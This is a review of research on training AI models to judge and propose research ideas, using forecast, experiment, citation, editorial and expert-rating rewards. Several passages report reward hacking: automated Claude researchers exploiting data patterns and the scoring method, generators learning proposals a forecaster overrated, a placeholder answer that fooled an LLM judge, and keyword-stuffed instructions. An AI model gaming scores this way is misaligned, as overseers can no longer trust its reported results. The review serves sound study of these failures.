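The model may also have seen the answers already, since language models are trained on much of the internet, possibly including the papers that report the results. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues tested the model on ideas from after its cut-off date and blocked its search tool from retrieving later papers. Hindsight could still have influenced the summaries, because they came from finished papers whose authors knew which method had won and may have described it more carefully.

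The evidence from Mule and colleagues is weaker on this point. Their main test ideas date from the same years as the training ideas, so the 77.1% doesn't show that the model can predict future research. On another set of ideas, from 2024 onwards and in fields outside language processing, their best models scored between 46% and 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. These scores are above the 25% expected from guessing, but the large advantage from training had almost disappeared. Both the date and the subject had changed, so either or both could be responsible. More encouragingly, one of their models scored 67.5% on test pairs supplied by Wen and colleagues, which covered several fields and shared no ideas with its training set.

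New experiments give the best protection against leakage. Bansal and colleagues tested their 288 ideas for the study, so the results had not been published before. They also reduced the bias towards success by asking for changes that would make the score worse in half the cases. But the tasks were old public competitions, and the models had probably read about what worked in them. In Lee and colleagues' study, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 71.5% on pairs where both programs were new to the model, though every task had appeared in training. Leakage seems unlikely to explain most of the forecasting skill, but the highest reported accuracies probably overstate how well these models would do on a new problem.

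### From ranking ideas to proposing them

Even a perfect ranking can only find the best idea on the list. Foster and colleagues estimated this limit for their agent by letting it run all 15 modifications at every step and counting only the time taken by the one it kept. The average score rose to 0.748, compared with 0.729 for the version with pilot experiments. Choosing better among the same proposals could therefore add little more, and further progress would have to come mainly from better proposals.

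A forecaster can help with those too, if its predictions serve as the reward for a second model that writes the proposals. The main advantage is lower cost. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a typical reinforcement learning run would need to score 25,600 proposals. If scoring each one required training a model for 45 GPU-hours, the scoring alone would cost over $16 million. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) had already replaced such training runs with a language model's predictions, but warned that the predictions could differ from the real results.

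Lin and colleagues started with 100 real experiments. They gave the records to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which predicted how much each new proposal would improve a language model. They then used the predictions to train a smaller model to make better proposals. At three points during training, they ran the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the results to its records, for a total of 200 real experiments.

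They then tested the smaller model by running its proposals on tasks it hadn't trained on. For standard language models, its average proposal made results worse before training and better afterwards. The average gain was more than twice that of GPT-6 Sol's proposals, even when GPT-6 Sol could consult 300 experiment records. About 39% of the trained model's proposals still made results worse, down from 70% before training. Training the model to imitate past proposals didn't work, even when the researchers kept only the successful ones, so it seems to have needed a score for its own attempts.

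The fresh experiments were essential. In a version without them, GPT-6 Sol at first picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time, but by the end of an extended training run its accuracy had fallen to 37%, worse than chance. The smaller model had learned to make proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. For example, GPT-6 Sol predicted that a certain change to Nanochat's training algorithm would help when it did harm, and the share of Nanochat proposals containing that change grew from 30% to 79%. In the version with fresh experiments, the first batch showed that the change did harm, and the share fell to 8%. This is proxy gaming with a forecast as the proxy, and regularly adding real results corrected it. In one stretch of training, 69 new experiments were enough to support rewards for over 14,000 proposals.

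Lin and colleagues have therefore answered the objection for proposals that aim to raise a given score. They used no ratings of ideas as the reward, but they chose the score, which measured how well the resulting model predicts text. Their method also favours whatever is likely to raise that score most, whereas Greenblatt wanted to choose experiments for what they would reveal. An experiment that will probably fail can be the best one to run if its result would settle what to do next, but a forecaster trained to pick the highest-scoring ideas would rank it near the bottom.

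There is less evidence that models can judge the worth of an experiment in this broader sense. In *rTaste*, six leading models read recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, predicted whether each would succeed and ranked them. Other models judged the results. The six models' predictions were better than assuming the average success rate. Their top-ranked experiment was the most valuable one more often than chance, but not clearly more often than the experiment they had written down first.

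## The case for experiment results: rewarding ideas by running them

Forecasts can be wrong, so the most direct way to reward a research idea is to run it. In the automated Stanford system of Si and colleagues, one model proposes an idea, another codes it, and the measured result becomes the reward.

A system can learn from that reward in two ways. Evolutionary search keeps the ideas that scored well and shows them to the model, which varies and combines them. The model's parameters, also called weights, don't change, so whatever the system learns stays in its list of ideas. Search may find excellent results, but without the list the model is no better at the next problem than it was before. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that the model proposes better ideas without needing the list.

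### Search and training on the same problems

Si and colleagues tried both methods on the same two problems. The pre-training problem was to speed up nanoGPT, a program that trains a language model with 124 million parameters. The post-training problem was to improve on GRPO as a way of teaching mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Their search started with a batch of 50 or 80 new ideas. In the next round, half the batch combined and varied ideas that had beaten the starting program, while the other half had to be different from earlier ideas. Later rounds devoted a larger share of the batch to the variations. Within ten rounds, the search had improved on both starting programs by a wide margin.

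| Problem | Starting program | Best idea from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: time to reach a target loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Post-training: accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

The 2.1-minute human record comes from a public contest in which people build on each other's programs, while the 68.8% is the best score by a student in a Stanford course. The search's narrow win over the student doesn't mean much, because its 69.4% is the highest of hundreds of scores on the same validation problems and is probably partly luck.

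With GPT-5 and the same number of ideas, search that used the feedback found better pre-training programs than simply asking for new ideas each time. But the ideas from GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ones as the rounds went on. Sonnet reached its 69.4% by finding that a simpler algorithm than GRPO worked better in this set-up and then tuning that algorithm's settings.

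Reinforcement learning went much worse. Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on the measured results of 128 or 256 ideas per round. On the post-training problem, the average idea's accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, but the accuracy of each round's best idea showed no clear trend. On the pre-training problem, the model increasingly proposed one of two simple changes: replacing one standard component with another, or averaging saved copies of the model. These made up 51 of the first 128 ideas and 119 of 128 by the end.

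Even the rise in the average may not mean that the ideas got better. An idea that fails to run scores zero, and the unmodified post-training program already scored 48%. If every idea that ran had merely matched that program, an increase in the share that ran from 53% to 71% would account for the whole gain. For pre-training, the increase would be from 63% to 80%. The model may have learned mainly to propose ideas the coding model could implement. Si and colleagues found signs of this. Ideas that followed long reasoning were less likely to run, and the model's reasoning became shorter during training.

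Standard reinforcement learning raises the average reward, whereas a researcher usually needs one very good idea. Suppose a safe kind of idea always gives 50% accuracy, and a bold kind gives 65% one time in five but otherwise crashes and scores 0%. The bold kind averages 13%, so training steers the model away from it. But a laboratory that ran 20 bold ideas would have about a 99% chance that at least one reached 65%.

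### How to keep the ideas varied

Si and colleagues tried three remedies. They showed the model ideas from the previous round, rewarded longer reasoning, and penalised ideas that resembled earlier ones. None produced a clear gain in the early rounds, so they stopped.

It is not clear whether the learning objective or the coding model is to blame. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) turned this into a test question, in which a model reads the Stanford results and tries to pick the follow-up that the original researchers proposed. The answer marked correct is to improve the coding agent so that complex ideas can run. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose that answer. Opus 4.5 noted that over 90% of ideas had run in some tests, concluded that coding was solved, and chose to fix the objective. Its answer was marked wrong but seems reasonable,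 since Si and colleagues also called for better learning algorithms.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) changes the objective. Instead of the average reward, training maximises

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where *R* is an idea's reward and β sets how much the highest rewards count. As β grows, the objective comes closer to caring only about the best result. In the example above, the bold kind of idea becomes the better choice once β exceeds about 11. A high β has a cost, though. *CURIO* (2026) points out that it can stop the model from exploring directions that score badly now but might lead somewhere, and so adds a bonus for outputs that are hard to predict.

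The reward rule can greatly affect results even when the experiments and the measure of success stay the same. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compared several rules on three small tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is the starting program and 1 is the best human result. A model rewarded whenever it beat the starting program averaged 0.21, while one that got the full reward only for passing a threshold set by its other attempts averaged 1.03. Three tasks are too few to justify recommending the second rule, but a gap this large suggests that the Stanford failure was due more to one training method than to execution rewards in general.

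A loss of variety can also be hard to see. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the history of changes to a large company's product recommendation system, including whether each change had worked. The reward came from a second model's predictions of those results. During training, the wording of the model's ideas stayed nearly as varied, but their methods narrowed to a few families.

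A more accurate reward made the ideas even less varied. The most common family of methods made up 49% of ideas with the least accurate predictor and 62.5% with the most accurate one. If one family really does score better on average, an accurate reward will favour it more consistently, and the model will stop trying the others.

Zou and colleagues therefore subtract part of the advantage that an idea gets from belonging to a successful family, except for the best idea in each family. When they ran the ideas in the real system, the top-ranked idea worked about as often as before (69%, up from 68%), but the chance that at least one of the top three worked rose from 79% to 83%, so variety is more useful to a laboratory that can try several ideas.

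### Anthropic's automated researchers

The best-known success with execution feedback involved no weight updates at all. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. As a stand-in, researchers have a weak model label training examples and try to get a stronger model to learn more from them than the weak one knows. The score is the performance gap recovered:

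$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's accuracy} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the weak teacher is 60% accurate and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, then reaching 75% with the weak labels gives a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in compute and model fees. Each agent proposed ideas, ran its own experiments and posted its findings where the others could read them.

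This result is impressive, but the comparison isn't fair. At eight hours a day, two people would have worked about 112 hours, and they were tuning old methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect choosing methods by their scores on the test set, and some of the 0.97 is probably a fit to that set.

The agents also gamed the score. Some exploited patterns in the data unrelated to the problem, and others exploited the scoring method. The researchers had predicted none of this. When they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits, and a limit on submissions helped only when it was too strict to be practical. A measured result is therefore harder to game than a forecast only if the measurement is sound.

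Because of this, the tests on other data are more informative than the headline score. The best idea also worked on held-out mathematics and coding data. Another idea worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on what the strong model could already do without training, and the strong model was much worse at judging code. The researchers then tried a third idea with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they implemented it poorly, but also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

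People made many of the decisions that a research leader would normally make. They chose the problem, the score, the two models and the datasets, and put considerable effort into making the data hard to game. They also gave each agent a different, loosely described starting direction. Agents given no direction soon converged on a few approaches, made slower progress and finished with a lower score.

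Wen and colleagues suggest that the directions may have helped by adding variety rather than by supplying the missing taste. If taste means only picking directions that turn out well, they write, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity." Their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. But variety was useful because one training run took less than two hours on small models, so nine agents could pursue nine directions and drop most of them. A laboratory that can test only three directions at full scale still has to pick them well.

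The agents did use some judgment within each direction. Evolutionary search uses only an idea's score, but an agent can read the training logs, notice that one bad setting made the run unstable, fix it and try again. Interpreting results this way is part of experimental taste, and in the team's early tests, agents with no fixed workflow did it better than agents that had to follow one. For example, they would test an assumption with little compute before starting a full run.

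### Rewarding a good replication

Not all research has a single score to raise. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) use a looser kind of execution reward in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. They built *Replica*, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. Each task gives the model a paper with one results figure removed, and the model has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to redo the experiments behind that figure. Few of the original experiments fit in that budget, so the model has to decide what to shrink without losing the point of the experiment. It also has to work out, by trial and error, many details that the papers leave out.

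The reward comes from a rubric, which is a list of criteria for marking the work.

1. The researchers wrote a short set of general instructions for marking replications.
2. Claude Opus 4.7 used them to write a separate rubric for each task, without seeing the missing figure.
3. A GPT-5.5 agent inspected the code, the logs and the figure the model had produced, and compared that figure with the original. It could rerun the code.
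4. It gave marks from 0 to 1 for the match with the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, use of the compute and scientific honesty. The average was the reward.

The model they trained, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters and plans the work, while a much larger coding agent does the programming. The GPT-5.5 judge also estimated how much each of Faraday's steps had contributed to the result, which directly addresses the credit assignment problem. When the researchers removed these estimates late in training, performance collapsed after about 50 updates.

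Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks it had trained on, and on 60% of 68 unfamiliar tasks from other sciences. The same kind of judge that trained Faraday also graded these tests, so some of its lead could come from learning what that kind of judge scores highly.

Human experts provide a partial check on the judge. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank attempts at ten tasks on which their judge disagreed most with a simpler one. The judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.19 with the experts', and the experts' rankings had a correlation of only 0.30 with each other (by Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order). Leaving ties aside, the judge agreed with an expert on about 60% of pairs, and two experts agreed on 65%. When the two judges disagreed about a pair, experts sided with the rubric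 63% of the time, which could be chance. In a separate test on attempts where the judge strongly favoured Faraday, experts ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 cases. The judge's rankings therefore reflect something that experts value, but the experts don't agree with each other enough to support a much stronger conclusion.

No person rates Faraday's attempts during training, but Replica's reward still depends on human standards. People wrote the general instructions that define what counts as good science, picked papers that the field already admired, and checked every task by hand. The models that write and apply the rubrics learned their standards largely from human writing. The original figure is a real experimental result, but it accounts for only part of the mark. It would therefore be hard to teach a model better standards than the judge's with such a reward.

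Falck and colleagues argue that rubrics may also reduce proxy gaming. A model can learn to game a fixed metric, but a judge that examines the whole attempt afterwards can penalize tricks nobody foresaw. In the cases they inspected, Faraday tended to run the real experiment where other agents took shortcuts. In one case, Faraday stopped its coding agent from building a network by hand and had it train the network as the paper described. This is encouraging, but a language model judge is also a proxy, and with longer training the model might find the judge's blind spots.

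### Taste, or better search

All the experiments with a numerical score face the objection that they teach a system to raise a number somebody else chose. Falck and colleagues, who object strongly, think that what agents discover by raising a benchmark score tends not to generalise, and that hardly any of the steps toward great inventions were taken with the invention in mind.

*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) suggests that at least some ideas found by optimizing one score are useful beyond it. It collected ideas from short searches with different targets and reused them to build a better language model at a larger training scale. The final program drew on ten recorded ideas from four kinds of search, though the records don't show how much each one contributed. The result also doesn't show that any model had become a better judge of ideas.

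Proponents usually reply that a model can learn judgment from repeated search, as game-playing systems such as AlphaGo's successors do. Search finds a better move than the network's first guess, training teaches the network to guess that move, and the next search starts from a better guess. A researcher's intuition may develop similarly, from many experiments whose details they have forgotten.

*PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running the same evolutionary search with and without training. A small model proposed ideas, judged whether they were new and chose which to run. Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the code, so the small model's reward depended less on whether it could program. Early in the search, when ideas differ widely, each one earned credit for beating the group's average. Later, when most candidates are small variations on a good program,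 each one earned credit for raising the best score in the group.

On a task about spreading work evenly across chips, both versions reached a near-perfect score, but the version with training needed half the search budget. On tasks about recommending videos and predicting the effects of protein mutations, it finished with better solutions. Changing the weights therefore improved the search beyond what a record of past attempts could do alone. However, Yan and colleagues trained the model separately for each task, and what it learned on one may not help on others.

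*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that on coding tasks where every attempt gets a detailed score, performance peaked after one or two updates and then fell as the model became too narrow. It also notes that *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, which trains for about 50 updates, never compared its method with sampling more attempts using the same compute. But *Surprisal-Guided Selection* used only 320 attempts in its experiments, while *Learning to Discover at Test Time* used 25,600, so both results may be right.

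The recommendation model is a better example of something like intuition, because its first guess is good before any search. Its top-ranked idea improved the system 69% of the time, compared with 32% for human experts and 31% for GPT-5.5. But it had learned from that same system's history, so its skill is closer to a long-serving engineer's expertise than to general research taste.

Faraday also did well on sciences it had never trained on. It improved without retraining when the researchers gave it a stronger coding agent, so it had learned more than how to manage one particular agent. The researchers also spent 24 rounds rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions in response to the judge's feedback, but this closed little of the gap. What Faraday learned was apparently hard to write down, and researchers often describe taste the same way.

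Lin and colleagues trained a proposal-writing model on some experimental set-ups and tested it on others. Together with that work, these results make it likely that execution rewards can train experimental taste, at least for problems similar to those in training. None of these experiments rewarded a model for choosing the problem. Wen and colleagues expect that as agents take over proposing and testing ideas, the main bottleneck in alignment research will be designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. Deciding what such an evaluation should measure is a form of problem selection, which people did in all of these experiments.

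## The case for human evaluations: citations, editorial decisions and expert ratings

Experimental results can provide a reward for solving a problem well, but someone has to choose the problem first. Researchers judge each other's choices when they cite some papers and ignore others, and editors do the same when they accept or reject submissions. Millions of these judgments are already on record, and they reflect the value of the question as well as the quality of the answer.

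A single reviewer's verdict is unreliable. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, cite an analysis of 48 studies in which peer reviewers' agreement averaged 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But if reviewers make different errors, those errors should largely cancel out over thousands of decisions. Gong and colleagues argue that a field's journals therefore embody a standard that no individual reviewer could write down, and that a model can learn it from examples. Such a model might judge research better than any of the people whose verdicts it learned from. It would need no new ratings, though its training signal would come entirely from past human verdicts.

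### Training on citations

Tong and colleagues applied this idea to citations on a large scale. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, has three steps.

1. Build pairs of papers, matched by field and date. The more cited paper leads by at least eight citations, and by at least 30% of its own total. Physics supplies 83% of the 720,341 pairs.
2. Train a judge. A language model reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing and picks the paper it expects to have more citations. It gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
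3. Train an idea generator. A second model reads the title and abstract of a recent paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

An idea that beats five of its seven rivals gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. The reward is relative, so the best of eight dull ideas gets the same reward as the best of eight brilliant ones.

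The judge with 30 billion parameters improved on every test. An answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the same paper in both orders of presentation.

| Test of the judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the same period as the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training data ends | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Mathematics papers, after training on computer science alone | 79.9% | 83.3% |
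| Physics papers, after training on computer science alone | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Biology preprints, a field absent from the training data | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |

The judge's accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers that appeared after the release of the model it was built on, so it can't simply have remembered the answers. It also improved on pairs of papers linked to the same professor, so it didn't depend only on recognising famous groups. Training on computer science evidently helps it judge physics papers too, although the gain is only about 40% as large as with training on every field.

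But the tests are easier than the choices researchers face. In the first test, the more-cited paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The conference test paired submissions whose reviewer scores were in the top tenth with submissions in the bottom tenth. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without special training, so citation training mainly brought a much smaller model up to the level of a leading one.

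The citation counts also cover a short period. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over the unlimited future, but they counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, when those papers were at most about a year and a half old. Counting this early favours work that others can use immediately. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers attract few citations at first.

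### Ideas that nobody tried

Raters also preferred the ideas of the larger of the two trained idea generators to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when it started from papers published after its training period. Its average win rate against three leading models of the time rose from 30% to 54% with training.

But the raters were those same three leading models, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. Tong and colleagues defend the raters by noting that the models' majority vote was right on 84.4% of real citation pairs. That is good evidence that the models can judge papers by human researchers, but weaker evidence that they can judge ideas from a generator trained to win a language model's approval.

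One of their own comparisons suggests that this matters. They trained a second generator with a version of the same judge model that had not yet been trained on citation data. That generator still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time, and 70.5% on the later papers, so most of the improvement the raters saw didn't require citations. The generator may have partly learned what language models prefer. Using three raters only partly addresses this, because models share some preferences. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* found signs that when models prefer a different research direction than a paper's authors do, their preferences partly overlap.

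Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the raters, favoured one of the trained generator's ideas as "more elegant, better-branded", and another partly for its "trending, scalable methodologies". These are sensible reasons to predict that a paper will have more citations, which was the question, but poor reasons to use a month of a laboratory's compute on it. The generated abstracts also claimed improvements on benchmarks, although no experiments had been run. In real abstracts, such claims usually have experiments behind them, so training a judge on real abstracts does little to teach it to discount invented claims.

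### Predicting where a paper appeared

Gong and colleagues think citations are the wrong record to learn from, because they take years to accumulate and depend on the authors' connections and the journal's prestige. They trained models on editorial decisions instead. Experts sorted the journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers. Gong and colleagues then reduced each published article to a short pitch containing the research question and its theoretical framing, and trained models to predict the tier of the journal it came from. Training the main set of 24 models took about $80 in fees and 72 GPU-hours.

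In management research, 48 journal editors and editorial board members did the same task, each judging eight of the 120 pitches.

| Who chose among the four tiers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading models, on average | 31.1% |
| Individual editors, on average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of the editors, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on editorial decisions | 59.2% |

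The trained models did nearly as well or better in the other seven fields, where the best scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. Their confidence also helped predict their accuracy. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, they were right 94.6% of the time on average. Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason before answering, but it scored only 40.3% in management. They suggest that this kind of judgment is easier to learn from examples than to put into words, though they tried only one version of the reinforcement learning method.

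This result doesn't show that the model knows good research better than the editors do, because the test uses the journal's decision as the right answer. If a top journal published a weak idea and an editor correctly rates it as weak, the editor's answer counts as wrong, while a model that repeats the journal's mistake gets credit. The journal had also seen much more than the pitch. A dull question with a superb dataset can reach a top journal, and a model can learn which topics tend to come with superb datasets. An editor who judges the question on its merits won't use that clue.

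Much of the model's lead may also come from having learned where the boundaries between tiers lie, since it had studied 4,479 labelled pitches. The editors agreed on exact tiers barely more often than chance would predict, but they agreed moderately well on the rough order of the pitches. The leading AI models also had trouble with exact tiers, and six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest one. When the task was to pick the better of two pitches, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% without training on editorial decisions and 84.3% with it. A reward only has to put ideas in the right order, so this eight-point gap is a better guide to what the training adds than the 28-point gap between the best trained model and the leading models' average.

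The models' performance also depended on the period and field of their training data. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent management articles, compared with 58.3% for one trained on newer decisions, and it put too many pitches in the top tier. GPT-4.1 trained on management averaged only 37.9% in the other fields. It probably learned, in part, the habits of particular journals. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought, and they recommend using the models to sort submissions for human reviewers.

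### Asking experts directly

Citations and editorial decisions come after researchers have finished the work. A laboratory needs to judge proposals before the work begins, and it can ask experts to rate them. For their *TASTE* benchmark, Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers rate 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6.

After the discussions, agreement between researchers was only 49% across all comparisons. It improved only where a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and these cases made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Discussion alone therefore didn't cause the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%.

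Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More care would fix most of these. In another 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment could often settle the disagreement. But in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Neither researcher need have made an error in those cases, so averaging their scores would only produce a compromise.

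AI models did poorly on the final 92 comparisons. Their accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, with Anthropic's Fable 5 scoring highest, compared with an estimated 77% for the researchers. (On the 50 pairs where a second researcher had scored both proposals, the researchers agreed 83% of the time.) With so few comparisons, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so most of the models may have done no better than chance.

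At least one of the models' weaknesses looks fixable. They gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its motivating question, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers.

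A few examples of researchers' ratings helped some models but not others, and models often used them to look up which techniques a particular researcher liked. Learning the judgment behind the ratings would probably take many more examples, which are expensive. The ratings took about 90 hours of researchers' time, which costs roughly $10,700 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, or $116 for each comparison in the benchmark. At that rate, a set as large as the citation pairs would cost over $80 million.

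### Learning one researcher's taste

If experts disagree partly because they value different things, a developer could train a separate model for each expert. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin et al., 2026) did this for two PhD researchers, who each rated 2,000 AI-written ideas from −2 to 2. For each researcher, it trained a reward model to predict their ratings, then used that model to train a small idea generator. In blind comparisons with ideas from GPT-4.1, by then an old model, one researcher preferred their own generator's idea in 19 of 30 cases and the other in 17 of 30. Random choices would produce a combined total of at least 36 out of 60 about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the generators had learned the researchers' tastes.

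The reward models provide clearer evidence. Each predicted its own researcher's preferences best, with accuracies of 76.6% and 80.0%. But when Gu and colleagues swapped the two models, accuracy fell only to about 75% for both, so most of what each model had learned from one researcher also applied to the other.

Gu and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings from three language models. These reward models predicted the two researchers' preferences with 46% to 67% accuracy, even though they had access to a literature review that the other reward models lacked. AI ratings are therefore a poor substitute for human ones, at least when they come from these three language models, which were smaller and cheaper than the leading ones.

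*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needed far fewer ratings. Its system scores each proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and generality, and estimates how much weight a typical researcher gives each one. It then adjusts those weights for an individual and adds rules for special cases. If one proposal is more novel and another more general, two people with different weights can make opposite choices even if they agree on every score. Fan and colleagues observed such opposite choices among real researchers.

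They tested the system on seven quantum computing researchers, using 15 comparisons from each to learn their taste and another ten to check its predictions. The system scored 69.3% on a measure of accuracy that gives more weight to confident answers, compared with 47.9% for a language model that had the 15 comparisons in its prompt. But the weights and rules for a typical researcher scored 68.0% without any personal adjustment. With only 70 test comparisons, the 1.3-point difference could easily be chance.

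Both studies are small, but they suggest that a developer can combine researchers' verdicts without losing much. Although researchers' tastes differ, a shared standard predicts most of what individuals prefer.

### Whether a model can surpass the people it learned from

Averaging explains how a model could surpass an individual expert, and also why it might go no further. Suppose a rater's score for a paper is

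$$\text{score} = q + b + e$$

where *q* is the paper's true quality, *b* is an error that the whole field shares and *e* is the rater's own error. If *n* people rate the paper, the correlation between their average score and its true quality is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}}$$

where each σ is the standard deviation of that part of the score. More raters shrink the last term but leave the shared error unchanged. Say that individual errors vary twice as much as quality does, and shared errors half as much. If all three follow bell curves, the number of raters has the following effect.

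| Raters | Correlation with true quality | Picks the better of two papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.88 | 84% |
| Unlimited | 0.89 | 85% |

Pooling ratings makes the judge much more accurate than any individual rater, but beyond some point adding more raters doesn't help. A model that perfectly learned the field's average verdict would still be wrong 15% of the time, and its mistakes would be those that everyone in the field makes.

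The editorial study contains some evidence of shared error. Gong and colleagues also collected ratings from 174 junior researchers, with about 21 ratings per pitch, compared with about three from the editors. The juniors' majority vote was right 40.8% of the time, no better than the editors'. This is partly because the juniors were individually less accurate, but pooling seven times as many opinions should have helped more if their errors had been independent. They seem to have shared a standard that differed from the journals'.

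Researchers often make the same mistakes because they follow the same fashions. Papers on a popular topic collect citations partly because so many people are writing about it. A judge trained on those citations will favour the topic, and a generator trained against that judge will propose more of it. This is a serious weakness in a reward for problem selection, because some of the most valuable questions are ones the field has wrongly neglected. But fields neglect most questions for good reason. In *IdeaTaste*, expert reviewers gave their lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas matched no human paper.

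Citations also contain evidence that reviewers didn't have at the time of publication. Researchers often cite a method because they tried it and it worked, so a citation count partly reflects the experimental results of thousands of people. A model that learns to predict citation counts from abstracts could have more foresight than the reviewers.

Fan and colleagues use hindsight in training. A teacher model sees what happened after a proposal, including later papers and the community's response, and rewrites the instructions of a student model that sees only the proposal. With hindsight, the student's accuracy at predicting which of two proposals a typical researcher would prefer rose from 53% to 67%. However, a panel of language models supplied the reference answers, so the gain doesn't show that the student came closer to the truth.

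A model trained on human verdicts can therefore probably judge papers better than a field's members did at the time, up to roughly the level of their later judgment. To find out whether it can go further, researchers could train a judge only on early citations and test it on papers that became influential after a decade of neglect. If it ranked those papers no higher than researchers did at the time, it would have learned the field's fashions as well as its taste.

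### What happens when a generator trains hard against a judge

Judging is harder when the judge's scores are used as a reward. Tests measure a judge's accuracy on papers or proposals whose writers weren't trying to fool it. A generator in training makes thousands of attempts, and the updates reinforce whatever scores well, including anything the judge overrates.

Suppose one idea in a thousand contains a phrase that the judge greatly overrates. If a laboratory uses the judge to choose the best of ten ideas, the phrase will appear in only about 1% of batches and do little harm. If the laboratory instead trains a generator with the judge's scores as the reward, the phrase will eventually appear and earn a high reward, and after enough updates it could be in almost every idea. The judge would then be nearly useless, even though its accuracy on ordinary ideas had not changed.

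*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened repeatedly. A generator proposed a solution to a research question, and a language model judge gave a reward if the solution matched the abstract of an accepted conference paper on that question. Some generators learned to write very long or very vague ideas. One learned to write a placeholder, such as "the answer part", instead of an idea. The judge had the real abstract, so it filled in the placeholder during its own reasoning, found that the result matched, and gave full reward for an idea the generator had never written.

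Salimi and colleagues tried over fifty sets of instructions for the judge. In the version they settled on, two models debate the match and a third decides. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, a simple judge gave 15% of its rewards to ideas that didn't deserve them, and the final version gave none. But the examples came from earlier training runs, so they contain only the tricks that generators had already found.

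Even subjects with definite right answers have this problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that language models that judge mathematics without special training are easy to exploit with reinforcement learning. A judge can also be exploited without changing the generator's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote a model's instructions to raise a judge's score. Certain keywords raised the score, and the rewritten instructions made the model open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software directories its designers used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

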